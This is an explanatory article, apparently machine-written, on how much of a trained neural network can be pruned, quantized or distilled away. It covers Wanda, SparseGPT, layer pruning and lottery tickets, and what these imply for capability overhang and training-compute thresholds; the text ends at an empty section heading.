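# Removable capacity in trained neural networks and what it implies for capability overhang and compute thresholds

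## What does it mean for part of a trained network to be removable?

The removable capacity of a trained neural network is the share of its weights, bits or computation that engineers can remove while the network still does nearly as well on stated tests. Companies usually shrink models to run them on cheaper hardware or to serve more people from the same machines. Removable capacity also interests people who forecast how fast AI could improve and people who write laws about large models.

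Most of the examples in this section use Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in April 2024. The model is old, but Meta published its size, its training data and the computer time used to train it. *Small LLMs* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its July 2024 update, Llama 3.1 8B, is the most common choice in earlier work on cutting down language models.

### Weights, layers, tokens and loss

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by tables of weights and passes the result to the next layer. After the last layer, the model assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Llama 3 8B has about 8 billion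 weights, 32 layers and a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and it represents each token as a list of 4,096 numbers.

Loss measures how bad those predictions are. For each token in a text, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token when predicting what came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The model's loss on the text is the average over all its tokens.

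Training starts with random weights and searches for ones that make the loss small. The computer runs some text through the network, measures the loss, calculates which direction to change each weight to reduce it, and moves all the weights a small step that way. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) writes the step as θ → θ − η∇L, where θ is all the weights, ∇L is the slope of the loss and η is the step size. Developers repeat this over trillions of tokens. After that the weights stay fixed, and running the model, called "inference", means using them to read and produce tokens. Compression normally starts from these finished weights.

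### Two rules for the cost

The unit of computation here is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, meaning a single addition or multiplication. Two rules of thumb cover dense models, in which every weight takes part in processing every token. With P for the number of parameters and D for the number of training tokens:

- running the model costs about 2P FLOP per token;
- training it costs about 6PD FLOP in total.

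The 2 arises because, for each token, the computer multiplies each weight by one incoming number (one operation) and adds the product to a running total (another). Training includes that same forward pass and then a backward pass, which calculates how the loss depends on each weight and on each layer's inputs. The second calculation is needed to continue the backward pass through the layer below. Each calculation takes about as much compute as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 to the original 2, for a total of 6. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used both rules, as did OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The factor of 6 is still standard. For example, *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of predicting how models improve with scale, uses it to estimate training compute.

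Llama 3 8B has P = 8 × 10⁹, and Meta trained it on about D = 15 × 10¹² tokens:

- training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP;
- running: 2 × (8 × 10⁹) = 1.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token.

Dividing the first figure by the second always gives three times D, which here is 45 trillion tokens. Training the model therefore took as much computation as running it over 45 trillion tokens, or 45 billion exchanges of a thousand tokens each. Meta reports that training used 1.3 million hours of computing time, or 148 years on a single chip, on H100s, the Nvidia chips that many AI data centres used at the time.

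For Meta's largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion training tokens, the training rule gives 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) also reports 3.8 × 10²⁵. This agreement is weaker evidence for the rule than it looks, since Meta may well have used the same rule to calculate its figure.

Both rules leave out attention, the step in which a model compares each token with the ones before it. This comparison uses no weights of its own, and the compute it takes grows with the length of the text. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, gives the extra training compute as 6SdL FLOP per token, for a text of S tokens and a model with L layers that represents each token as a list of d numbers. For the 8B model on texts of 8,192 tokens, that adds about 13% to the rule's estimate. At 131,072 tokens, attention takes more than twice the compute that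 the rule estimates. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, P in both rules has to be the number of active parameters, although the memory must still hold all the parameters.

### Memory, running cost and training cost

A model's weights take up memory even when no one is using it, running it takes computation for every token, and training it takes a great deal of computation once. Developers can trade these against each other, as Meta did with Llama 3 8B. Meta (2024) put the compute-optimal amount of training for a model of this size at about 200 billion tokens. Beyond that point, a larger model trained on less text would reach a lower loss with the same training compute. Meta used 75 times as many tokens, which makes the 8B an overtrained model. The company acknowledged that a larger model could match it with less training compute, but said people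 generally prefer small models because they are much cheaper to run.

Pruning compresses a trained network by deleting weights, or whole units or layers. Quantization uses fewer bits to store the weights, and sometimes to do the arithmetic. Distillation instead trains a model that is smaller or takes less compute to run, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher.

von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026), in *UniComp*, applied all three to Llama 3.1 8B and measured what each one saved. The table gives some of their results.

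| Version of the model | Size on disk | GPU memory in use | FLOP per forward pass | Tokens per second | Time to compress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits per weight | 14.96 GB | 20.39 GB | 1.92 trillion | 41,498 | – |
| Pruned: half the weights, anywhere | 14.96 GB | 20.39 GB | 1.92 trillion | 42,337 | 41 seconds |
| Pruned: two in every four weights | 14.96 GB | 20.39 GB | 1.92 trillion | 71,194 | 41 seconds |
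| Quantized to 4 bits (GPTQ method) | 5.40 GB | 10.53 GB | 1.92 trillion | 41,562 | 10 minutes |
| Half the layers removed, then distilled | 8.46 GB | 13.73 GB | 1.03 trillion | 78,606 | about 140 hours |

In the second row, setting half of the weights to zero saves almost no memory or computation, because the pruning program leaves the tables of weights in their old shape and the computer still stores the zeros and multiplies by them. The model in the third row has the same number of zeros, but in a regular pattern that circuits in recent Nvidia chips can exploit. It runs 1.7 times as fast but takes up as much memory as before. On Google's TPU v4 chips, which lack those circuits, Xu and colleagues found that models with either kind of zeros trained at practically the same speed as dense ones.

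Quantization to 4 bits did nearly the opposite. The file shrank by 64% and memory use by about half, while the number of tokens per second hardly moved. This method compresses the stored weights only and keeps the numbers that flow between layers at 16 bits. The computer performs just as many multiplications, so a model that now fits on a much smaller chip is barely cheaper per token on a busy large one. (The delay before an answer did fall, from 955 to 730 milliseconds.)

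The distilled model improved in every column of the table that concerns running it, but the last column shows that producing it took an estimated 140 hours. Von Rad and colleagues based that estimate on the developers' description, and it assumes a cluster with 20,480 GB of GPU memory, as much as 256 chips of 80 GB each.

None of these methods recovers any of the 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP that Meta had already used. They can reduce training compute only for the next model, if a developer makes it by pruning an existing one instead of training it from random weights. The French company Mistral AI did this for the model family described in *Ministral 3* (2026). It pruned a model from 24 billion parameters to 14 billion, trained the result with the parent as teacher, and pruned again to 8 billion and then to 3 billion. The new models needed between 1 and 3 trillion training tokens, compared with 15 trillion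 for Llama 3 and 36 trillion for Qwen 3, a comparable Chinese family.

Token counts somewhat understate the compute this method uses, because the teacher also has to process the text. By the two rules, training the 14-billion-parameter student takes 84 billion FLOP per token, and running the teacher takes another 48 billion. Someone also had to train the parent, a point Xu and colleagues make about pruning in general. Whether a developer counts that training depends on whether the parent already exists for other reasons.

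### Removable by what standard?

How much of a network is removable depends on which abilities are tested afterwards. The smallest Ministral has 87.5% fewer parameters than its parent but scores higher on MATH, a set of competition problems (60.1 against 55.8). Judged by that test alone, the removed parameters were surplus. However, its score falls from 81.0 to 70.7 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and from 79.3 to 59.2 on the factual questions of TriviaQA. On MathVista, where the problems come with pictures, it falls by more than half, from 51.3 to 23.3. The gain on MATH is probably due more to the additional training than to the deletions. Common claims such as "90% of the network can go" should therefore state which tests were used and how much training followed the cut.

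Even without such extensive retraining, whether part of a network seems removable can depend on the test. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of Llama 3.1 8B and briefly retrained the rest on answers written by the intact model. The pruned model kept about 90% of the original's performance on tests where it only had to rate ready-made answers, but 63% on tests where it had to write a solution or a program itself. A damaged model has many chances to make a mistake in a long solution, and the researchers also found that pruning directly harmed simple arithmetic.

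A figure for one model also can't be assumed to hold for another. Von Rad and colleagues used the same method to delete half the weights of Llama 3.1 8B and of Qwen 2.5 7B, an Alibaba model of almost the same size. Llama kept 84% of its performance on knowledge tests and 40% on reasoning tests, while Qwen kept 90% and 79%.

Whether part of a network counts as removable also depends on how large a drop in performance is acceptable. Kaplan and colleagues trained many language models of different sizes and found that, given plenty of data, loss is proportional to P^(−0.076), where P is the number of parameters. Halving the parameters therefore raises the loss by about 5%. If a 5% rise is acceptable, half of such a network counts as removable without any pruning, because a network half the size could be trained instead. If a 20% rise is acceptable, the replacement can be eleven times smaller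 (1.2 to the power 1/0.076 is about 11), and 91% of the original counts as removable. These figures show only that small models are worse than large ones by a known amount. A claim that 90% of a network can be removed becomes interesting when the drop in performance is much smaller than this formula predicts for a model trained at the reduced size.

### Overhang, takeoff and thresholds

A capability overhang is capability that people could quickly gain from existing models, methods and hardware but have not yet used. LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of the early writing on AI risk appeared, has an entry for a narrower version, "computing overhang", in which new algorithms suddenly get far more out of existing computers. Takeoff is the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, and people have long disagreed about how fast it would happen. A compute threshold is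 an amount of training compute above which a law or policy places duties on a model or its developer. Regulators can compare a planned model with a threshold before training starts, because 6PD depends on only two numbers, both of which the developer has already chosen.

If a large part of today's models is removable, the chips that now run one copy might soon run several. That would be a capability overhang, and it might make takeoff faster. If a small model can hold most of a large one's ability, a law that applies above a training compute threshold might not cover the small model.

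## How many weights can be deleted from a trained network?

Pruning is the most direct test of removable capacity. Nearly all pruning methods score every weight by how much deleting it would hurt the network, set the lowest-scoring weights to zero, and adjust the remaining weights, either with a formula or with more training. They rely on scores because an exact search is impractical. Frantar and Alistarh (2023) point out in *SparseGPT* that finding the best weights to delete from even a single layer, together with the best values for the others, is an NP-hard problem, and no known algorithm solves large cases of it exactly in a practical time.

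### Choosing what to delete

Magnitude pruning scores each weight by its size. This goes wrong when some inputs are much larger than others. Suppose a unit computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, with w₁ = 0.1 and w₂ = 0.5. To see what inputs a unit usually gets, engineers run a sample of text, called the calibration data, through the network. Suppose this sample has two tokens. The first gives x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 2, and the second gives x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0. The intact unit outputs 2 for the first token and 1 for the second.

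Magnitude pruning deletes w₁, since 0.1 is less than 0.5. The outputs drop to 1 and 0, so both are off by 1. Deleting w₂ would have given 1 and 1, with only one output off. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, proposed a method called Wanda that gets this case right. Its score is

|w| × ‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ is the size of the weight's input over the whole calibration sample (square each value, add the squares, take the root). Here ‖x₁‖ is √200, or about 14.1, and ‖x₂‖ is 2. The scores are therefore 1.41 for w₁ and 1.0 for w₂, and Wanda deletes w₂. The square of the score is exactly the total squared change in the output when that weight alone disappears.

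This correction is very important for large language models because, in those above roughly 6 billion parameters, a few of the values passed between layers are about 100 times as large as the rest, and a small weight that multiplies one of them can have a large effect. Wanda also ranks each weight only against the others that feed the same output, so every output loses the same share of its inputs. Sun and colleagues found that this helps with language models but not with image classifiers.

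### Repairing the rest

Wanda is a simplified version of a much older idea. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990), started from the error of the whole network. After training, the error is near a minimum, where its slope is close to zero. The cost of changing a weight then depends on the second derivative, which measures how sharply the error curves upward. Deleting the weight u_k changes it by −u_k, and this gives the score

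s_k = h_kk u_k² / 2,

where h_kk is the second derivative of the error for that weight. If the error is the squared change in the output of the two-weight unit, s_k equals the square of Wanda's score, and both methods delete w₂.

Le Cun, Denker and Solla tested their score on a network that read handwritten postal codes and had 2,578 parameters. The score predicted the rise in error well for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters. After that, the error rose more than predicted, partly because the score treats each deletion as independent of the others. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 parameters, or 60%, with hardly any change in the error.

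Hassibi and Stork, in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, brought the interactions back in the early 1990s, with a method they named Optimal Brain Surgeon. Let H be the table of second derivatives for every pair of weights, and H⁻¹ its inverse. The score for weight q is

L_q = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq),

and the same calculation gives the best adjustment to all the weights once w_q has gone:

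δw = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) H⁻¹e_q,

where e_q is a list of zeros with a one in position q. In the example, this formula deletes w₂ and raises w₁ from 0.1 to 0.15. The outputs become 1.5 and 1.5, which is closer to the original 2 and 1 than the unrepaired 1 and 1.

| | Delete w₁ | Delete w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude score | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Wanda score | 1.41 | 1.0 |
| Squared change in output, no repair | 2 | 1 |
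| Squared change in output, other weight adjusted | 1 | 0.5 |

Deleting the wrong weight can do damage that retraining cannot repair. Hassibi and Stork trained a nine-weight network on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage each deleted a weight the network needed, and no amount of retraining fixed it. Optimal Brain Surgeon deleted a different weight and adjusted the remaining ones, after which the network made no errors.

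For a modern model with 8 billion weights, though, H would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to be practical. SparseGPT avoids this by pruning each layer separately, aiming only to keep that layer's output on the calibration data as close as possible to the original. H then depends only on the layer's inputs, so a layer with 4,096 inputs needs a 4,096 by 4,096 table.

Each output of the layer loses a different set of weights, so each would normally need its own matrix inverse. SparseGPT works through the inputs in a fixed order and, after each deletion, adjusts only the weights that come later in that order. All the outputs can then share one sequence of inverses, which reduces the computation by a factor about equal to the width of the layer. Frantar and Alistarh used this method to prune a 175-billion-parameter model in about four hours on a single chip. Wanda is faster because it skips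 the adjustment. It computes the scores for a 7-billion-parameter model in half a second, while SparseGPT takes more than three minutes.

### Image classifiers

The most famous pruning results are from image recognition. In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks*, Han, Pool and colleagues (2015) alternated plain magnitude pruning with retraining for several cycles. They cut AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet photo-labelling competition, from 61 million weights to 6.7 million, and its error rate went from 42.78% to 42.77%. They cut VGG-16, a larger classifier, from 138 million weights to 10.3 million, and its error rate fell slightly.

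These networks were easy to prune. About 59 million of AlexNet's 61 million weights were in three fully connected layers, where every input has a weight for every output. Han and colleagues kept only 9% of the weights in the two largest of these layers, but between 35% and 84% in the convolutional layers, which scan the image with small reusable filters. The convolutional layers do over 90% of the computation, so a ninefold cut in weights reduced the computation only threefold. Han and colleagues also mention that other designers had already replaced the fully connected layers with simple averaging and matched the best results of the time. Many of the deleted weights were therefore in layers that the field was about to drop.

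The amount of training data probably mattered too. AlexNet had about 50 weights for each of its 1.2 million training photos, whereas Llama 3 8B was trained on almost 1,900 tokens per weight. The comparison is loose because a photo contains far more information than a token, but a network with 50 weights per example can spare many of them.

The tenfold figure also depends on a lot of retraining. AlexNet took 75 hours to train and another 173 hours to retrain after pruning. Without retraining, Han and colleagues could delete only about half of the weights before accuracy fell.

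However, large fully connected layers can't be the whole explanation. Frantar and Alistarh note that current methods easily remove 90% of the weights of ResNet-50, a later classifier with just one such layer. Image classifiers in general seem to have a larger share of removable weights than language models.

### Deleting single weights from language models

Papers on language models often report perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely tokens.

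Frantar and Alistarh deleted half of the weights of OPT-175B, a model that Meta released in 2022, without retraining it. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text improved slightly, from 8.35 to 8.21, and its average on five standard tests went from 70.3% to 70.5%. They could delete 60% of the weights, about 100 billion, with little damage. Magnitude pruning could safely remove only about 10% of the same model's weights, and at 50% it raised perplexity above 40,000.

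Pruning harmed small models more. SparseGPT raised the perplexity of the 2.7-billion-parameter OPT model from 12.5 to 13.5 and that of the 125-million-parameter version from 27.7 to 36.9.

Sun and colleagues did the same with Meta's LLaMA models from 2023. The table compares each pruned model with an unpruned one that has about as many weights as the pruned model has left. It gives the average accuracy on seven tests in which the model rates ready-made answers, then the perplexity.

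| Model | Intact | Half deleted by Wanda | Ordinary model of about half the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 13B | 62.6%, 5.09 | 59.3%, 6.15 | 7B: 60.0%, 5.68 |
| LLaMA 30B | 65.4%, 4.77 | 63.6%, 5.24 | 13B: 62.6%, 5.09 |
| LLaMA 65B | 67.0%, 3.56 | 66.7%, 4.57 | 30B: 65.4%, 4.77 |
| Llama 2 13B | 63.0%, 4.57 | 60.8%, 5.56 | 7B: 59.7%, 5.12 |

Three of the four pruned models beat the ordinary one on accuracy, but only the 65B does on perplexity. The accuracy figures may hide some of the damage, because a multiple-choice test measures only whether the model still ranks the right option first, while perplexity depends on every token of a text. Judged by perplexity, half the weights in most of these models were not removable in any interesting sense, at least before retraining.

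Performance declines steeply when more than half the weights are deleted. When Sun and colleagues deleted 70% of LLaMA 7B's weights, its perplexity rose from 5.7 to 84.5. With SparseGPT, which also adjusts the remaining weights, it still rose to 29.7.

These models are also fairly old, and the tests are forgiving. Von Rad and colleagues deleted half of the weights from newer models, and those models did worse on reasoning tests, especially Llama 3.1 8B.

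### Removing layers and experts

Removing whole layers is cruder but makes the network smaller on any hardware. Each layer in a language model adds a correction to the list of numbers it receives and passes on the sum. If the list's direction barely changes, the layer did little, and engineers can remove it and connect its neighbours directly. ShortGPT, a method by Men and colleagues, scores layers by this change in direction on calibration text. *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov and colleagues, 2024) argues that the later layers do little. A review by Shrestha and colleagues found that models kept over 80% of their accuracy on multiple-choice tests after losing 20 to 25% of their layers.

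Su, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *GPTailor*, used ShortGPT to prune Llama 2 and three fine-tuned variants of it, and reported the best result for each size. On the MMLU exam, the pruned models scored within the range of the intact variants. The 7B scored 43.7 with 27% of its weights removed, against 43.0 to 48.3 for the intact variants, and the 13B scored 53.5 with 25% removed, against 53.5 to 55.9. But on XSum, where the model summarizes a news story, the pruned 7B scored 12.4, against 18.8 to 22.5 for the intact variants.

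Su and colleagues then built a better pruned model by combining layers from the variants. With about a quarter of the weights removed, it kept 97.3% of the 13B's average performance across 14 tests. But its summaries scored under 17, while those of the worst intact variant scored 19.5. The average can easily stay high despite such a drop because most of the tests are multiple-choice.

Engineers can also delete whole experts from mixture-of-experts models. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router that sends each token to a few of them. Engineers can count how often the router picks each expert on calibration text, or measure how much each expert changes the output, and delete the least important ones. Suppose a layer has 64 experts and uses 8 per token. Deleting 32 of them halves the memory the layer's experts need, but the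 computation per token stays the same because every token still passes through 8. An expert that is idle on the calibration text may also be essential for other kinds of text, so deleting it could harm the model's performance there.

### Where the damage shows

Much less of a network appears removable when the tests require written answers. Llama 3.1 8B's scores on such tests fell even when Shrestha and colleagues removed far less than a quarter of its 32 layers and applied the same brief fine-tuning afterwards. The table gives the share of the original score that remained on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), on MBPP+ (short programs) and on average across four tests with written answers.

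| Layers removed | GSM8K | MBPP+ | Average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (6%) | 93% | 73% | 86% |
| 3 (9%) | 93% | 56% | 80% |
| 6 (19%) | 82% | 53% | 70% |
| 8 (25%) | 76% | 39% | 63% |

To test whether answer length explains all of this damage, Shrestha and colleagues used sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, which have single-digit answers that take only one token to produce. Qwen 2.5 7B got 96% of them right when intact, 37% with a quarter of its layers removed, and 74% after fine-tuning. In another test, the model had to supply one missing closing bracket in a line of code. Its accuracy fell from 85% to 40% after pruning and recovered only to 49.5% after fine-tuning. Errors can't build up over a long answer in either test. In an otherwise sensible solution to a word problem, one pruned model calculated 32 × 6 as 364.

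Models trained for one kind of task might have more weights to spare, since they no longer need most of their other abilities. In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) tested this on versions of Qwen 2.5 specialised in mathematics and in code. They removed neurons, the individual units in the feed-forward block, which is the part of each layer that processes each token separately. They scored each neuron by how much more active it was on the model's speciality than on question answering and everyday conversation, then deleted the neurons with the lowest scores. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K for the mathematics models and on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, for the code models. Arrows lead from the score just after pruning to the score after fine-tuning.

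| Neurons removed | Maths, 7B | Code, 7B | Maths, 1.5B | Code, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 85.4 | 84.0 | 62.8 |
| 5% | 93.3 → 93.1 | 81.7 → 82.9 | 82.5 → 82.6 | 47.6 → 48.8 |
| 15% | 89.2 → 90.3 | 74.4 → 82.9 | 76.5 → 78.7 | 38.4 → 51.2 |
| 25% | 82.9 → 86.1 | 59.8 → 78.1 | 63.0 → 69.5 | 22.0 → 43.3 |
| 35% | 57.9 → 73.8 | 43.3 → 68.3 | 22.4 → 51.3 | 6.7 → 31.1 |

Siam and colleagues conclude that these models tolerate the removal of up to about 15 to 20% of their feed-forward neurons and then decline steeply. That fits three of the columns, but the small code model lost a quarter of its score when 5% were removed. Removing 15 to 20% of these neurons reduced the 7B model's memory use by 11 to 15%, which is a better guide to the share of all weights removed.

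A better score might raise the threshold. Siam and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron equally active in mathematics and conversation gets a low score and is deleted early. Accuracy depends heavily on which neurons are deleted. When they deleted the 10% with the highest scores, accuracy fell to nearly zero, while deleting the lowest 10% lowered the 7B mathematics model's accuracy by about two points.

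Pruning also damages a model's ability to end its answers. With 30% of its neurons removed, the 7B mathematics model repeated itself until it hit the length limit in 99.7% of its answers, often after giving the correct solution. Fine-tuning reduced that share to 23%.

### What fine-tuning recovers

Fine-tuning works well when the deleted weights are scattered through the network. Sun and colleagues deleted half the weights of LLaMA 7B and trained the rest for three days on four chips. Training raised accuracy on the seven tests from 54.2% to 58.2%, against 60.0% for the intact model, and lowered perplexity from 7.26 to 5.98, against 5.68. The pruned model's loss fell from 14% above the intact model's to 3% above it. The formula from Kaplan and colleagues predicts that a model trained at half the size would have a loss about 5% above the intact model's. After fine-tuning, but not before, the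 pruned model may therefore be slightly better than a model trained at that size. This comparison is rough because Kaplan and colleagues fitted their formula to different models and text.

Removed layers are harder to compensate for. To give their pruned models the best chance of recovering, Shrestha and colleagues trained all the remaining weights on GSM8K's training problems, with solutions written by the intact model, and then tested the models on GSM8K. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 0.9% to at most 51.5%, compared with 79.3% for the intact model. Qwen 2.5 7B's rose from 2.1% to 65.2%, compared with 89.4%. The training solutions were mostly correct (86% for Llama and 94% for Qwen), so their quality doesn't explain the shortfall.

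More data didn't help much either. When the researchers gave the pruned Qwen about ten times as much general training data, it kept 54% of its original GSM8K score instead of 33%, but its MBPP+ score fell from 40% of the original to 26%. The average over four tests moved from 47% to 48%. With a quarter of the layers missing, fine-tuning on this scale seems to shift ability from one task to another. Far longer training can do more, as the Ministral models show, but it costs the developer a good part of the price of training a new model.

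### How much can go

The removable fraction ranges from about nine tenths, for old image classifiers with long retraining, to perhaps a tenth, for language models that lose whole layers or neurons and are tested on writing out solutions. Around half can be removed when the deleted weights are scattered, but only if the model is judged on less demanding tests. The last column of the table shows the share of the intact model's score that remained.

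| Model | What was removed | Test | Fraction removed | Score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet and VGG-16 | Single weights, long retraining | Labelling photos | 89% and 93% | All |
| OPT-175B | Single weights | Ready-made answers | 50% | All |
| LLaMA and Llama 2, 7B and 13B | Single weights | Ready-made answers | 50% | 90–97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Single weights | Reasoning | 50% | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Single weights | Reasoning | 50% | 79% |
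| Llama 3.1 8B | Layers, brief fine-tuning | Ready-made answers | 25% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Layers, brief fine-tuning | Written answers | 25% | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Layers, brief fine-tuning | Written answers | 6% | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5 Math 7B | Feed-forward neurons | School mathematics | 15% of neurons | 94% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | Feed-forward neurons | Programming | 15% of neurons | 87% |

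## Could the smaller network have been trained from the start?

Training compute is proportional to the number of parameters under the 6PD rule. If developers could train a network a tenth of the size on the same data and get the same result, nine tenths of the compute they use on the large one would be wasted. But the extra weights may be necessary during training, in which case that compute isn't wasted, even though engineers can delete the weights afterwards.

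Ordinary pruning can't show whether the smaller network could have been trained from the start, because it begins with a trained network. However, Han and colleagues found that a pruned network retrains well when it keeps its surviving trained weights and badly when some layers are given new random weights. The *‘NN sparsity’ directory*, a bibliography by the writer Gwern, makes the broader claim that small networks "typically cannot be trained from scratch".

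### The lottery ticket experiment

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proposed that a large network with random starting weights already contains a small part that could train to full accuracy alone. They called such a part a winning ticket, and looked for it as follows:

1. Give the network random starting weights, and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the network fully.
3. Delete the smallest 20% of the remaining weights.
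4. Reset the surviving weights to their values in the copy.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the smaller network.

The reset in step 4 was new. The starting weights form a list, θ₀, and the mask m is a list with a 1 for each weight kept and a 0 for each weight deleted. The ticket is m ⊙ θ₀, the two lists multiplied entry by entry. The hypothesis is that some mask with few ones gives a ticket that can be trained to at least the full network's accuracy in no more training steps than the full network takes.

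The table gives the lowest density at which Frankle and Carbin still found winning tickets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains small photos in ten classes.

| Network | Data | Weights | Lowest density |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 266,000 | 3.6% |
| Conv-2, Conv-4 and Conv-6 | CIFAR-10 | 4.3, 2.4 and 1.7 million | about 2% |
| ResNet-20 (the paper calls it Resnet-18) | CIFAR-10 | 271,000 | 11.8% |
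| VGG-19 | CIFAR-10 | 20 million | 1.5% |

Many tickets also learned faster than the full network. LeNet's tickets at 21% density reached their lowest loss on held-back data in 38% fewer steps, and Conv-2's at 8.8% density reached theirs 3.5 times as fast.

As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept each mask but drew new random starting weights. LeNet then began to lose accuracy at 21% density, compared with 2.9% for the tickets with their original starting weights. The surviving weights moved further during training than the other weights did, so they hadn't simply started close to their final values.

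### What a ticket costs

If each round deletes 20% of the remaining weights, a fraction 0.8ⁿ of the original weights is left after n rounds, or 10.7% after ten. Each round needs a full-length training run, and training the final smaller network (the "ticket") takes an eleventh run. For Llama 3 8B, eleven runs would take about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 14 million chip-hours. Frankle and Carbin often trained a network 15 times or more, so they left out ImageNet.

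Later runs would take less compute on a machine that skipped the deleted weights. The ten runs before the final one would then take 1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8⁹, or about 4.5 times the compute of a full training, while training the ticket instead of the full network saves 0.89 of a full training. The search always takes five times as much compute as one use of the ticket saves, whatever the final density. A developer would therefore have to train the same ticket more than five times to save compute overall. This is conceivable, since some tickets for image classifiers also work on other image tasks, but few developers need to train the same network so often.

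Deleting all the unwanted weights at once requires only one training run before the ticket itself is trained. Frankle and Carbin also found tickets this way, though they were larger than those found by deleting weights in stages. The developer still has to train the full network before knowing which part of it to train.

### Why larger networks needed a later reset

Frankle and Carbin found winning tickets in ResNet-20 and VGG-19 only after changing how they trained the networks, for example by raising the learning rate (the step size) gradually from zero. The standard method failed on ImageNet. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) reset a pruned ResNet-50 to its starting weights and retrained it to 73.7% accuracy, 2.4 points below the full network. Deleting weights at random instead gave 73.1%.

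The remedy was to reset the weights to their values from slightly later in training, which researchers call rewinding. *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) reports that values from step 500 were late enough for ResNet-20 and from step 100 for VGG-19. ResNet-50 needed values from about 5.5% of the way through training.

To find out why, Frankle and colleagues looked at the randomness in training. A network sees its training examples in random order, so two runs that start from the same weights end with different ones. The researchers made two copies of a network at training step k, trained them with different random orders, and measured the error of the mixtures αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are the final weights and α runs from 0 to 1. If the error stays roughly constant as α changes, the two networks are linearly mode connected, which means, in effect, that both runs ended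 in the same low-loss region.

When the copies split at the start of training, only LeNet passed this test. In the larger networks, the error between the two end points rose to the level of random guessing. ResNet-20's copies ended in the same valley if they split after 3% of training, and ResNet-50's if they split after 20%. Pruned networks reached this point sooner, after 5.5% of training for ResNet-50. At high sparsity, they matched the full network's accuracy only when training restarted from about that point or later. A plausible explanation is that a mask suits the valley where the run that produced it ended. If the weights are reset to a point before that valley was determined, the next run may end in a different one.

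With the best reset point, ResNet-20 kept its accuracy down to 13.4% density and VGG-16 down to 1.2%. Frankle and colleagues also tried random masks, which preserved accuracy down to 16.8% density for VGG-16 but only down to 80% for ResNet-20. Most of VGG-16 was therefore surplus on CIFAR-10, and developers could have trained a much smaller network without searching for a mask. ResNet-20 is about fifty times smaller, and a much smaller share of its weights could be removed unless the mask was chosen well.

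### Masks without training, and masks before training

Some masks work on untrained weights. *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets* (2019) describes masks that lift an untrained network far above the 10% accuracy of guessing on MNIST. *Slot Machines* (2021) recounts that in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), a masked, randomly weighted ResNet-50 matched a smaller trained network, ResNet-34, on ImageNet. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (2021) reports that masked random networks reached 92 to 98% of the performance of trained models on translation, although they used pretrained tables to turn words into numbers.

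Mathematicians have since proved that such masks exist. As *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates* (2026) summarizes the result, a large enough random network contains a part that approximates any given target network. A small example makes this less surprising. Ten random numbers between −1 and 1 have 1,024 subsets, and for almost any value in that range, at least one subset will usually have a sum within 0.01 of it. Deleting the numbers outside that subset therefore has much the same effect as setting a weight.

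These results don't reduce the compute needed for training, though. The random network has to be larger than the one it imitates, and finding the mask is a form of training. One early method learns a probability of keeping each weight, so it has as many numbers to adjust as ordinary training.

A good mask would save compute if finding it took almost none. Several methods, including SNIP, GraSP and SynFlow, score the weights before training begins. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, compared them with ordinary magnitude pruning after training. All of them beat random deletion, but none reached the accuracy of pruning after training. The researchers then shuffled each mask within its layers, so that every layer kept the same number of weights but different ones. Accuracy stayed the same or improved. The methods had found a reasonable density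 for each layer, but their choice of individual weights did not improve accuracy. Shuffling a mask found after training does reduce accuracy.

### Deleting weights while a language model trains

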